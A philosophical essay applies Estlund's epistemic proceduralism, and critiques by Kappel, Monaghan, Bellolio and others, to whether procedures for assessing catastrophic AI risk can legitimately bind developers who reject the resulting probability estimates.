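# Epistemic proceduralism and AI risk assessment: justifying the process instead of the verdict

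## Epistemic proceduralism and the jury trial as its model

Epistemic proceduralism is a theory in political philosophy about why a decision can bind people who think it mistaken. The philosopher David Estlund developed it as a defence of democracy. He argues that a law binds because of the kind of procedure that produced it, including that procedure's tendency to reach correct decisions, and that the law still binds when the procedure gets the answer wrong. AI regulation raises the same problem. Suppose a public body studies the most capable AI systems and finds a serious risk of catastrophe, and a rule then restricts what developers may train or release. Some developers have read the same evidence and think the finding is off by a factor of a hundred, and nobody can run an experiment to settle who is right. Telling them that the finding is correct won't persuade them, because that is what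 they dispute. If Estlund's argument carries over, the regulator can defend the process that led to the finding without resolving the dispute over the finding itself.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. He is answering an ancient argument that democracy should give way to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. According to that argument, nobody would put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote, because most people know too little and a few know enough, and political stakes are just as high. Estlund concedes that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But he rejects the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you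 boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to the government over them, so expertise alone would have to justify political power.

Estlund illustrates the point with religion. Suppose one religion is true, along with everything it implies about politics, and a citizen mistakenly doubts it. If knowledge entailed authority, the believers ought to rule this citizen. Their knowledge would be a reason to accept them as rulers, but the citizen doesn't recognise that they have it, and he thinks this doubt blocks the inference from their knowledge to their authority. This objection depends on what the citizen believes, so it would hold even if legitimate government needed nobody's consent.

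Applied without limit, this point would rule out government altogether, since hardly any claim is accepted by everyone. Estlund therefore gives no moral weight to objections that depend on a crazy or vicious outlook, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others. He calls the outlooks whose objections do carry weight qualified points of view. Under his qualified acceptability requirement, a political justification must be acceptable to all of them. The idea comes from John Rawls, who spoke of "reasonable" citizens, but Estlund wanted a more neutral term. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (Estlund 2011), he explains that people who were reasonable in the everyday sense disagreed about racial and sexual equality not long ago, and he sees no reason why they should be owed justifications that fit those views.

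Critics can object that this counts too few points of view, and that sorting people into qualified and disqualified is elitist. Estlund answers that the only more inclusive position would count every point of view, so Nazis could defeat a sensible justification by rejecting it. Critics can also object that it counts too many, because a false view shouldn't be able to defeat a justification. Estlund replies that even if the pope really did have direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. If he is right, some mistaken views can defeat a justification, and anyone who cares about truth should accept this as a truth about justification.

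Estlund sets a low bar for objectors, as his response to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes shows. He grants that education tends to improve judgement, but in *Reply to Commentators* (2009) he points out that Americans with college degrees have at times been overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. Even after a correction for the known imbalances, someone could suspect that degree holders share other, still unknown traits that harm their judgement as much as education improves it. Several critics, among them the philosophers David Copp and Elizabeth Anderson, complained that this lets mere speculation defeat a proposal. Estlund replies that he asked for a ground on which to dismiss those who hold the suspicion as unreasonable, not for anyone to believe it, and he reports that no critic has supplied one. A panel of risk experts would face the same suspicion,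 so this report later considers expert panels as a form of epistocracy.

Estlund gives examples of qualified and disqualified views but no general account of what separates them. The examples may be enough for laws about religion. With AI rules, however, much depends on whether someone who simply rejects the probability of catastrophe holds a qualified view, and his examples do not settle that.

### Why a fair procedure is not enough

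If nobody's expertise licenses rule, a democrat might defend democracy by its fairness alone, whatever the quality of its decisions, because everyone gets an equal vote and an equal chance to speak. Estlund objects that, by this standard, a coin flip would do just as well. Tossing a coin between the options instead of voting, with or without campaigns beforehand, would give everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and would cost much less. Yet hardly anyone would accept the coin as a source of law. He thinks the natural explanation is that people want the process to take account of citizens' views because they expect those views to be somewhat intelligent, "maybe not to any high standard, but better than a coin flip".

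Girard (2018), in *Le démocrate doit-il renoncer à la vérité ?*, shows how much this argument depends on a particular notion of fairness. Estlund reasons that people turn to fairness to get away from disagreement about what is right, so the fairness they need is complete neutrality. A procedure is neutral in this sense if it is anonymous, meaning that changes in the personal characteristics of the people concerned would not by themselves change the result. A coin flip passes this test, but a rule that lets only men or only the rich decide fails it, and so does majority voting, because its result changes with voters' preferences. Someone who takes fairness to mean that each person's judgement should count equally will find the comparison between voting and a coin flip less persuasive.

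A third position ties the authority of a decision to its correctness. Girard reports two of Estlund's objections to it. Its defenders must show that democratic procedures get things right more often than anyone would believe, and they must ask outvoted citizens to accept that the majority is right because it is the majority. Epistemic proceduralism takes something from each rival. It holds that the procedure should tend to reach correct decisions, and that people still have a duty to comply when a particular decision is wrong.

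In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that democracy's laws bind because democracy performs better than random and is the epistemically best procedure "among those that are generally acceptable". More accurate procedures may exist, but they are ruled out if some qualified point of view rejects them. The best remaining procedure needs only modest epistemic value, meaning some tendency to reach correct results more often than a random choice would. By correct, Estlund means what a society as such ought morally to do, a standard he deliberately leaves vague. He offers no theory of truth and needs only the minimal claim that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust.

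Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends a version on which a democratic decision is legitimate if the process met conditions of political and epistemic fairness, with no appeal to a good outcome defined independently of the process. That may suit disputes about values, but it fits badly with the question of whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, because the procedure doesn't determine the answer. Estlund's version keeps an independent standard, so it is the one worth testing on AI risk.

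### The jailer and the wrong verdict

Estlund's model for epistemic proceduralism is the criminal trial. A properly conducted trial gives other people a moral duty not to privately punish a defendant who is acquitted, and gives the appointed jailer a duty not to release one who is convicted. Within limits, neither duty depends on the jury being right. If they did, each of us should act on our own opinion of the defendant's guilt, punishing people we think were wrongly acquitted and freeing those we think were wrongly convicted. Most people think that a vigilante or a jailer who acts this way after a proper trial does wrong.

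The trial's fairness alone does not explain this, since a coin flip would be equally fair to both sides. Estlund points to the features that connect the outcome with what actually happened: the presentation of evidence, testimony under cross-examination, adversaries on an equal footing, and deliberation by a group. Together they give trials a very imperfect tendency to convict only the guilty and not to free too many of them. If chance decided who went to prison, it would be hard to see why the jailer should give the result much weight.

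Estlund has no list of the truly guilty against which to score juries, so he infers from the parts of the trial process that it tends to reach correct verdicts. Each part would obviously help to sort true accusations from false ones, and he thinks that much is acceptable to every qualified point of view. His approach matters a good deal for risk assessment, which also lacks a list of right answers.

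Estlund says that a modestly reliable procedure gives a person with better information little reason to believe its results, but it does give moral reasons to comply with them and moral permission to enforce them. A jailer with private grounds for thinking the prisoner innocent can still think so, and say so, while keeping him locked up.

His duty has limits, though Estlund marks them only roughly. The trial must have been properly done. Jurors who put little effort into reaching good verdicts would deprive the system of the value on which its authority rests, and selfish, uninformed voters would do the same to democracy. Some laws are too unjust to create any duty. Estlund's account of what authority is adds another limit. In a case he takes from the philosopher William Edmundson, an ageing actor with a booming voice starts giving orders after a plane crash. The survivors ought to follow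 him because he is the one they can all hear, but his claim on them lapses as soon as he points the wrong way. Real authority, by contrast, tolerates errors so long as they "are not too great", though Estlund doesn't specify how great is too great.

### Legitimacy, authority and consent that nobody gave

Estlund distinguishes legitimacy from authority. Legitimacy means that the state is morally permitted to issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. The state lacks authority over a tax if the tax law has no tendency to make anyone morally obliged to pay, and it acts illegitimately if jailing a person for not paying is wrong. The state may have plenty of power in both cases, but power can be used well or badly, so having it doesn't settle any moral question.

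A government might act permissibly in fining a developer who breaks an AI rule, even if the developer had no moral duty to follow it and would have done nothing wrong by moving the work elsewhere. But a regulator who relies on developers to report their own test results honestly also needs authority, meaning that developers have a moral duty to comply.

Authority is the harder of the two to establish. Actual consent would establish it, but few citizens have consented to anything, and a theory that insists on consent ends in philosophical anarchism, the view that no state's decisions have a claim to obedience. Estlund's way round is normative consent: someone can be under an authority as if she had consented, when it would have been wrong to refuse. His fullest statement has nine steps, which reduce to these:

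1. If a person consents to an authority, she is under it.
2. A refusal to consent is null if it is morally wrong, and a null refusal leaves her in the authority situation she would have been in had she consented.
3. Nobody asked most citizens, but that matters only if being asked would have given them the power to block the authority. If a refusal would have been wrong, it would have been null, so they missed no real choice.
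4. It would have been wrong to refuse the authority of an epistemically competent democracy that also meets certain other conditions.
5. So the citizens of such a democracy are under its authority whether or not they consented.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Estlund supports this step by imagining people who have no system of criminal justice, and a group among them who devise something like the Anglo-American jury trial. Everyone needs such a system, getting people committed to obeying it is an urgent shared task, and promising to obey is each person's share of that task, so refusing would be wrong. This reasoning works only if the system has decent epistemic value that all qualified points of view can recognise, since nobody has a duty to promise to obey a system of trial by lottery.

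Henry Richardson, another critic, doubted that this carries over to an established society, where general trust might secure enough compliance without anyone promising to obey. Estlund replied with what he calls the compliance gap, the shortfall in obedience compared with a society whose members believed the law had authority over them. To indicate its size, he cites a US Internal Revenue Service estimate that Americans evaded $353 billion of tax in 2001. He guesses that much law-breaking depends on the lawbreaker thinking it justified, which would be hard to think after promising to obey. He presents this as a conjecture, and the tax figure doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show how much of the evasion came from a sincere moral view.

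Normative consent can put a person under a duty to comply, but it does not permit anyone to coerce her. Edmundson imagined a rich man who ought to give a starving man five dollars and refuses, and asked whether the money should count as given. Estlund says it should not, because the starving man would then be permitted to do things to the rich man, such as guard the money from him, and normative consent "permits nothing". He likewise holds that a refusal of sex blocks the act whatever the reasons for it. The permission to coerce has to come from a procedure with epistemic value that no qualified point of view can reject. Anyone who uses the theory to defend an AI rule therefore has to justify both the duty to obey the rule and the permission to enforce it. Estlund's argument about citizens also does not automatically apply to states, whose consent to international bodies raises separate questions.

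### Does the acceptability requirement have enough behind it?

Critics noticed early that Estlund argues from the acceptability requirement much more than he argues for it. David Enoch complained that Estlund gives it little positive support and that his judgements about who is qualified look ad hoc. Gerald Gaus made a similar complaint about the requirement, and also about the claim that democratic deliberation tends towards good decisions. Estlund admits the limitation but denies that it is a defect. In a short positive argument, he asks how anyone can be permitted to command and coerce people with conscientious and reasonable views when no available justification is acceptable to those people, given their beliefs. He then answers objections. In reply to the ad hoc charge, he points out that Enoch himself thinks it is bad to subject atheists to Catholic doctrine, though Enoch has no general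 theory of the good from which to derive that judgement.

By 2011 Estlund had named the method the provisional leap. When a step would benefit a theory and there is no strong reason to think it false, a theorist may take it provisionally, see what follows, and go back to check it if the results are promising. Estlund's example is Darwin, whose theory depended on some mechanism by which parents pass on traits, though he had no good evidence for any particular one. Estlund distinguishes this from the flying leap, which is to infer that a claim is true because it would make for a great theory. The distinction is sound, but people with a practical purpose can't keep a premise provisional for decades, as a philosopher exploring a theory can. A regulator who tells a company to stop training a model because of a procedure that "no qualified point of view can reject" is already relying on the premise.

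Copp's main objection concerned whose rejection counts. He would require only that a justification be acceptable to the qualified points of view that some present or future citizens actually hold, while Estlund requires that no possible qualified point of view could reject it. Estlund's reason is that people change their minds. It would be odd to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted in college, so a policy meant to last has to leave her what he calls "space to change". By the same reasoning, an AI rule could not rest on the fact that all the leading developers endorse it this year, since they may change their views by next year, and may have decent reasons for doing so.

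Copp also raised a problem about applying the requirement to itself. Estlund holds that the requirement can play a part in political justification only if no qualified point of view rejects it, and Copp rejects it. Estlund accepts that Copp is therefore disqualified, because he thinks that being qualified includes accepting the right account of who is qualified. To show that this isn't a trick, he imagines Mary, whose views are otherwise fine but who thinks that nobody who is mistaken about anything is owed an acceptable justification. Most people would agree that Mary's opinion about who qualifies disqualifies her view. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, had already objected to this kind of reply. If accepting the true standard is a condition of being qualified, then all qualified people accept the standard by definition, whatever it turns out to be, and the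 requirement is in effect exempt from its own test.

Lister makes the worry more concrete by arranging points of view along a line and calling a stretch in the middle qualified. For the requirement to pass its own test, everyone in the stretch must recognise everyone else in it and nobody outside. So someone at the right-hand edge must accept a distant view at the left-hand edge as qualified while rejecting a nearby view just over the boundary. But people's sense of who is reasonable tends to be centred on their own view. The same problem arises with estimates of catastrophic risk, which lie roughly along a line from negligible to near certain. Someone at one per cent may find an estimate of 0.01 per cent easier to respect than one of 90 per cent, and someone at 50 per cent will probably feel the reverse.

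I would add Lister's point about defaults, because it bears directly on who wins a deadlock.

The requirement works as a unanimity rule among qualified points of view, and when unanimity fails, Estlund's fallback is the absence of authority. Lister observes that this sets a high bar for any law, since the balance of reasons must favour it so clearly that nobody qualified could think otherwise. Libertarian objections to redistribution look reasonable enough to block it. People can also reasonably disagree about which option counts as doing nothing. A law against domestic assault makes the state more active against the batterer but less active against the neighbour who steps in to help, whom the state would otherwise treat as an assailant. The ambiguity is at least as bad with AI, because leaving developers alone looks like the absence of power only to someone who has already disregarded the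 people who think the developers are endangering them.

### Where equality comes in

Many people would say that democratic decisions bind because they treat citizens as equals. Lister notes that Estlund's theory gives procedural fairness no independent role and relies instead on epistemic merit, which must be recognizable from every qualified point of view. Anderson likewise thinks Estlund neglects equality and collective autonomy as parts of what makes democracy valuable.

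Estlund accepts the description and defends it. Replying to the philosopher Yuval Eylon, who worried about groups that always lose the vote, he argues that persistent losing is frustrating but wrongs nobody by itself. If a theocratic faction never wins, nothing has gone wrong. If a minority keeps losing and the resulting laws treat it unjustly, the wrong is the injustice of the laws, and giving the minority more influence would help only to the extent that it improved the laws. Equality enters his argument because unequal power must be justified. Anyone who wants to give some people extra formal power must be able to tell the others what is special about those people, in terms that nobody with a qualified point of view can deny. Majority rule avoids that burden because it singles nobody out.

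This leaves something out, I think plainly, when the decision concerns risk.

Being heard can matter to a person exposed to a danger, whether or not it improves the estimate. Estlund can count her testimony as evidence and her exclusion as a reason to suspect bias, but he cannot account for the complaint that she had a right to a say even if it would have changed nothing.

### How reliable a procedure has to be

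Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, accepts the general shape of the theory but argues that "better than random" is far too weak a standard. He imagines a criminal court that decides guilt by flipping a weighted coin, where the weighting and the mix of defendants make the result correct 50.01 per cent of the time. The court does better than chance, but nobody would accept its verdicts. He compares this to knowledge, where a barely reliable method of forming beliefs yields little or no justification. Similarly, a barely reliable procedure confers barely any legitimacy if legitimacy comes in degrees, and none if legitimacy requires a certain level of reliability.

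Suppose a court decides its cases by tossing a coin. Let g be the share of defendants who are guilty and p the chance that the coin convicts. The court is right in a share pg + (1 − p)(1 − g) of its cases. With a fair coin this is one half, whatever g is. If six defendants in ten are guilty and the coin convicts six times in ten, it rises to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, although the verdicts don't depend on the evidence and innocent and guilty defendants are convicted at the same rate. A court can therefore be right more than half the time without any ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Estlund himself remarks that random accuracy is not simple to define, because of false positives and false negatives.

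Estlund can also reply that his condition requires a procedure to be the best of the generally acceptable ones, and the coin court is not, since an ordinary jury trial does better. But that defence works only where something much better is available. For an unprecedented danger, the best acceptable procedure may itself be only slightly better than guessing, and then Monaghan's objection applies in full. One may still have good reason to follow such a procedure because it is the best there is. Monaghan points out that this justifies following the procedure by its consequences, and the result no longer gets its standing from the procedure.

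He adds two conditions. The first is that a procedure must not fail predictably in the case at hand. A world map drawn on the common Mercator projection is a reliable guide to the relative sizes of Germany and Belgium but a very poor one for Greenland and Africa, because it stretches land far from the equator. The map isn't defective, but a belief about Greenland's size based on it has little or no justification. A trial fails predictably in the same way when the judge has taken a bribe or the defence lawyer is incompetent, and the law already lets defendants get convictions overturned because of an incompetent defence. The second condition is that errors must be spread fairly evenly. If a court is right 90 per cent of the time and nearly all its errors fall on one minority, members of that minority can ask why they should obey a procedure that doesn't work for them.

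Someone might reply that such a court runs two procedures, a reliable one for the majority and an unreliable one for the minority. Monaghan rejects this because there is no obvious place to stop dividing procedures. If every relevant difference between cases makes a new procedure, each procedure has only one case and is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, and the theory reduces to the view that only correct decisions bind. The same difficulty arises in scoring forecasters, and it is serious for risk assessment. Whether a body that has judged chemicals well for thirty years is reliable about advanced AI depends on whether judging AI counts as the same procedure, which its record on chemicals can't settle.

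Gaus's doubts about competence lead to a similar point. He thought it plausible that discussion improves people's judgement only when they are all addressing the same question. Estlund agreed, and he claims no epistemic value for deliberation in which each participant asks what would be best for herself. A risk panel meets this condition if its members are all estimating the probability of one defined event, but not if some take "catastrophe" to mean human extinction and others take it to mean a year of serious power grid failures.

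### A verdict and then a rule

Estlund treats law-making as a single procedure in which citizens and legislators deliberate, vote, and produce a law. Risk regulation normally takes two steps. Someone issues a verdict, such as a probability or a finding that a risk is serious, and then someone makes or applies a rule that depends on it. The rule includes a threshold, the level of assessed risk at which the rule takes effect or an activity must stop. Criminal justice has the same two steps, though Estlund has no need to dwell on them. The legislature defines crimes and sets penalties, and the jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime.

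Either step can go wrong while the other is sound. Even an excellent panel of forecasters has no authority to bind anyone, and assuming otherwise repeats the expert/boss fallacy. A legitimate parliament that based its threshold on worthless estimates would have the right to make rules but a poor case for making this one. Justifying a rule on AI therefore requires defending how the verdict was reached and, separately, the choice of threshold and the authority of whoever chose it. The threshold depends largely on how much danger is worth accepting for what benefit, and knowledge about AI systems does not settle that.

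Estlund requires the doctrines used in political justification to be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and his definition of doctrines, which Lister quotes, includes "factual statements." The requirement therefore applies to a risk verdict too. If a rule rests on the premise that the chance of catastrophe is five per cent, that premise is part of the political justification, and qualified people who put the chance at 0.05 per cent seem able to defeat it. A defender of the rule can try to show that these people aren't qualified, or she can replace the premise with the claim that this procedure is an acceptable way to settle which figure the law will use. Only the second option uses epistemic proceduralism. Like the jailer, dissenters would then have to treat the figure as settled when they decide whether to train a model, but they wouldn't have to believe it and could publish their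 reasons for thinking it absurd.

The kind of verdict also changes what "better than random" can mean. A jury answers yes or no, and the defendant either did it or didn't. If a panel reports a five per cent chance of catastrophe, the outcome can't show whether the estimate was right. Counting correct answers is useless for rare events anyway, because a panel that always reported "no catastrophe this year" would have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened. That leaves the kind of support Estlund gives for juries, which is to ask whether each part of the process would help to sort good estimates from bad ones, in a way that people who dislike the estimate could still recognise. The parts of a jury trial have been used for centuries, and most people have a rough idea of why cross-examination exposes a liar. A procedure for assessing AI risk would have to earn that recognition from people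 who already suspect that its designers had the answer in mind.

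## Whether someone who rejects the probability has a qualified objection

Estlund developed his qualified acceptability requirement by considering disputes over religion and value. A developer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.05 per cent, when the regulator's panel puts it at 5 per cent, may share all of the regulator's values. She might even agree that a 5 per cent chance would justify the rule. She disagrees only about the number, and people normally leave such estimates to experts. She may therefore seem to have a mistaken belief rather than a political complaint.

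Estlund's requirement is a version of public reason, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces back to Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau. Proponents of public reason have written mostly about morals and religion. Rawls said in passing that citizens may appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", which leaves open what they may do when the conclusions are controversial.

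### Affirmers and Deniers

Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, asks whether someone who rejects the factual claim behind a policy has a qualified objection to it. He imagines a society that must choose one policy for everybody. One large group, the Affirmers, firmly believes a factual claim P, and another, the Deniers, firmly believes that P is false. Their values don't differ in any way that matters here, so they would agree about the policy if they agreed about P. They have argued for a long time and shared their evidence, but neither side will change its mind. Each has a theory of how the other side can seem rational and still be badly wrong.

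Kappel calls this a fact-dependent policy disagreement. His real-world examples are climate policy and the European rules on genetically modified crops. In a 2010 survey, 59 per cent of people in the EU disagreed that such food was safe for their family's health, although by his account no regulator or study had documented a risk. He admits that real disputes mix facts and values. His definition also covers people who differ only in the probability they give a claim, so P could be the claim that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least one per cent.

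He makes two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that fully rational people can remain confident after learning that others disagree, since people with different background beliefs can rationally trust different authorities. The second is that inaction is also a policy. Loosening the rules on modified crops would replace one set of coercive rules with another, and even a climate policy that coerced nobody would need defending, because choosing it depends on a view of the consequences.

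Kappel thinks legitimacy exists to reconcile people. Those who disagree about the right policy should at least be able to agree on which policy is legitimate, and respect it. He derives five requirements from this:

- Distinctness: being legitimate differs from being right or just, so a person can think a decision wrong and still legitimate.
- Determinateness: when the problem is well framed and the political system works, at least one option comes out as legitimate.
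- Accessibility: under the same conditions, people can identify the legitimate options and agree that they have done so.
- Non-arbitrariness: if a correct decision exists independently of the procedure, some of what makes a decision legitimate also tends to make it correct, or is evidence that it is.
- Reason-giving: people have some moral reason to comply with a legitimate decision, and reasonable people who believe it legitimate feel some pull to comply.

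Non-arbitrariness comes from Estlund's argument about the coin flip. Kappel adds that beating chance isn't enough if a considerably more reliable procedure is available. He defines a correct policy as the one that both groups would rank highest if they knew the truth about P.

He then tests eight candidates for what he calls a legitimizer, a property that makes a policy legitimate. Five involve no decision procedure. If the legitimate policy were the one the groups would choose with true beliefs, no decision could be legitimate but wrong, and groups that disagree about P could never agree on which policy qualifies. Requiring fully rational beliefs instead helps little. If the evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to P, each group will think it already has that attitude. If the evidence permits several, both groups may be fully rational, and the test selects no policy.

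A looser standard is what Kappel calls epistemic reasonableness. People meet it if they make a sincere and careful effort to find the truth, take account of readily available evidence, respond to it, and make no obvious mistakes. Affirmers and Deniers can each grant that the other side meets this standard, but then reasonable beliefs support opposite policies. If the standard were strict enough to admit only one belief, the two sides would argue instead about who met it.

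Perhaps the groups could settle on an option that both rank fairly high. Kappel wants to holiday in Denmark and his wife in Poland, but both put Italy second, so they go to Italy. This method gives no answer when there are only two policies and the groups rank them in opposite orders. AI policy often has a middle option, such as a duty to report test results, which lies between a ban and no rule at all. The two groups could converge on it, but that wouldn't make it the right policy, because a reporting duty may be nearly useless if the Affirmers are right about the danger.

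Under the last of the five tests, common ground, the groups set aside every belief they don't share and decide on the basis of the rest, which is close to what Rawls proposed for controversial science. Both groups could apply this test and it would give an answer, but the right policy depends on the belief they set aside. The outcome would be only loosely related to which policy is correct, and an Affirmer who sincerely expects a disaster would have little reason to comply with a policy that ignores it.

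### Voting, experts and elected officials

The remaining three candidates are procedures. The groups could vote on which factual assumption the law should use. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a large majority is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. But if most voters are Deniers and P is true, the second condition fails. Even when it holds, the losers won't believe it does, because they attribute the majority's view to manipulation, ideology or wishful thinking.

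Delegation to experts has the same problem at an earlier step, the choice of experts. Affirmers will tend to doubt the expertise of anyone inclined to reject P, and Deniers will tend to doubt the expertise of anyone inclined to accept it. Kappel thinks the groups can rationally keep disagreeing only if they also disagree about who the experts are. He allows that delegation probably meets all five requirements when both sides recognise the same experts.

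Elected officials could also adopt whatever view of P they choose, appoint the experts they like, and answer to the voters. Kappel thinks many democracies work roughly this way. But nothing in this arrangement connects the decision to the truth about P, and he suggests that people who favour it have given up the independent standard and count whatever policy a fair process settles on as correct. As with Peter's theory, that is an odd view to take of whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe.

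But Kappel tests each procedure in its most basic form, and a jury trial still works in a situation much like the one he describes. The prosecution and defence disagree about a fact, both have heard all the evidence, and neither will change its mind. They can still agree that the trial should settle the matter, because their opinion of juries in general doesn't depend on their opinion of this defendant. Affirmers and Deniers can no longer separate the two, because each group's explanation of why the other is wrong also applies to the voters and experts who would have to decide between them. So the strength of Kappel's argument against any procedure for assessing AI risk depends on how closely people's opinions of the assessors follow their opinions of the risk. Among people who argue about AI, the link is strong, but I doubt that it is complete.

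Kappel does not conclude that legitimacy is impossible here. He rejects the reply that legitimacy has nothing to do with factual disputes. Rawls and others say we need a theory of legitimacy partly because answers in morals and religion are so hard to establish, and contested facts can be just as hard to establish. Kappel also considers judging whole institutions instead of single policies. But that raises the question of which institutions for handling contested facts reasonable citizens would accept, and he has already found the obvious candidates inadequate.

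He has more hope for what he calls disjunctivism, on which different problems have different legitimizers and each problem needs only one that works. But it fails for groups so divided that they dispute the reliability of every available procedure. One could also rank legitimizers by how well they meet the requirements, though then someone has to decide how much reliability to give up for how much agreement. Or one could treat legitimacy as desirable where it is available, and let governments decide on expected utility, rights or fairness where it isn't. A regulator who takes this option can still act, but she can no longer tell the dissenting developer that he ought to comply because of how the decision was made, which is what the jailer's case was meant to show.

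### Does the state owe doubters a justification?

A much simpler response is to disqualify the Deniers. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, reviews several writers who do this, mostly about climate change. Catriona McKinnon places the denial of recent warming, or of its human cause, outside the limits of reasonable disagreement. Torcello grants that experts sometimes err but thinks it is never reasonable to prefer a non-expert's opinion to theirs. Zelic concludes that lay disputes about such facts are "mere disagreements", to which the duty of public justification does not extend. Harry Brighouse and Lister reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think empirical beliefs lack the close tie to a person's identity or deepest values that moral and religious beliefs have, so a law that relies on disputed economics doesn't raise the same moral problem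 as one that relies on a disputed doctrine of salvation.

Bellolio disagrees with all of them. He argues that factual and moral beliefs are often impossible to separate. Christianity depends on a historical claim about the resurrection, and in the United States a person's view of climate change has become a marker of political identity. Even where facts and values can be separated, both determine what a law requires, so he sees no reason why only one of them must be acceptable to the people bound by it. In an example he borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Church for centuries claimed political power in Europe under a decree of the emperor Constantine. The claim depended on a moral premise, that people should respect ancient decrees, and a factual one, that Constantine had issued this decree. It collapsed when scholars showed that the decree was a forgery, though nobody had challenged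 the moral premise.

Bellolio's third argument is about trust. Most people on either side of a scientific controversy take their opinion from people they regard as knowledgeable and well disposed towards them. He quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks conservatives who reject the expert view of global warming reason no worse than liberals who accept it, and that the liberals are "epistemically luckier" in whom they trust. If Levy is right, bad luck in whom someone trusts is a poor reason to deny them a justification.

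Kogelmann and Stich, whose 2021 chapter Bellolio discusses, extend this to government agencies, whose rules coerce people more directly than many statutes do and rely on scientific and economic claims. They hold that all citizens must be able to accept those claims, and that when people reasonably disagree about science, the state should rely only on what they share, as it should when they disagree about morals. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an ‘expert problem’?*, reports their example, the mathematical modelling behind the regulation of American health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, which very few people understand. If everyone must accept the facts behind a law on their own terms, this fairly mainstream health policy cannot be justified, and neither can most other laws. Reid finds this strongly libertarian result unacceptable in a pandemic, because it would rule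 out any effective response.

Kappel later moved towards the stricter camp. In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), he argues that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. He concedes that some rational and well-informed people may not accept this position, which he calls dogmatism, but he insists on it because he thinks it is philosophically well motivated.

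Bellolio's duty of justification demands less than it first appears to. He says that laws need not accommodate the belief that vaccines cause autism, but that people who hold it are still entitled to a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept. Nobody who rejects a claim can be expected to accept an argument that has it as a premise, so the state must either give up the law or defend to the doubters the procedure behind it, as Estlund would. Bellolio doesn't say how a state should meet the duty, so this extends his argument in a way he might not endorse.

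The two camps are closer on AI than on climate. McKinnon and Torcello need an expert view that the doubter departs from, but experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Reid describes the same difficulty in the early response to COVID-19. Where experts disagree, even a strong rule of deference to science gives only a range of permissible beliefs. Elizabeth Anderson proposed that lay people judge experts by their credentials, honesty and extent of agreement, and Reid points out that this works much better where a stable consensus exists, as in climate science.

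So a person who has looked at the evidence and rejects the panel's figure holds a qualified view of the risk, even on the strict account, and so does someone who thinks the figure far too low. Only the way they came to the belief would disqualify either of them. Reid's example is a man who wants the government to invest heavily in a COVID drug because of a hoax article he could have seen through in ten minutes.

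### The case against using the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to AI. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast owes people an explanation, unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse race, and the forecaster has to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy's burdens fall unevenly. They would if a government restricted the open release of AI models, because some people and companies would have to give up a good deal for a danger that they consider speculative.

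Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is an inductive estimate, which relies on past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see a scale, with coin tosses at one end, car accidents a little further along, political events such as a country leaving the euro further still, and extinction from AI beyond all of these. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

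A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the world works. Asteroid risk can be estimated this way because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but the assumptions behind those estimates are much less reliable and don't address whether people would lose control of the system.

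That leaves subjective estimates, which the two authors call feelings dressed up as numbers. A forecaster without a reference class or a theory can still ask to be trusted because of a good record. The two authors answer that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster's announcement of an alien landing, because the events are too different. The usual scoring methods are also very slow to reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare events.

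Defenders of forecasting reply that critics who call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" are also making forecasts, in words that readers interpret differently. They add that forecasting can be useful without a reference class. Nuclear escalation hardly has one either, and analysts still learn something by asking how much the odds would change if one side tried to retake a particular territory. Forecasts on shorter-term questions can also be checked against outcomes. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still denying that it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

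These are decent reasons for a government to read forecasts, but weaker reasons for it to coerce people based on one. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. The invasion question also resolved within months. The reply about records would be stronger if skill at forecasting AI progress carried over to forecasting catastrophe, which depends on how similar the two tasks are. This is a version of Monaghan's question about when two judgements belong to the same procedure.

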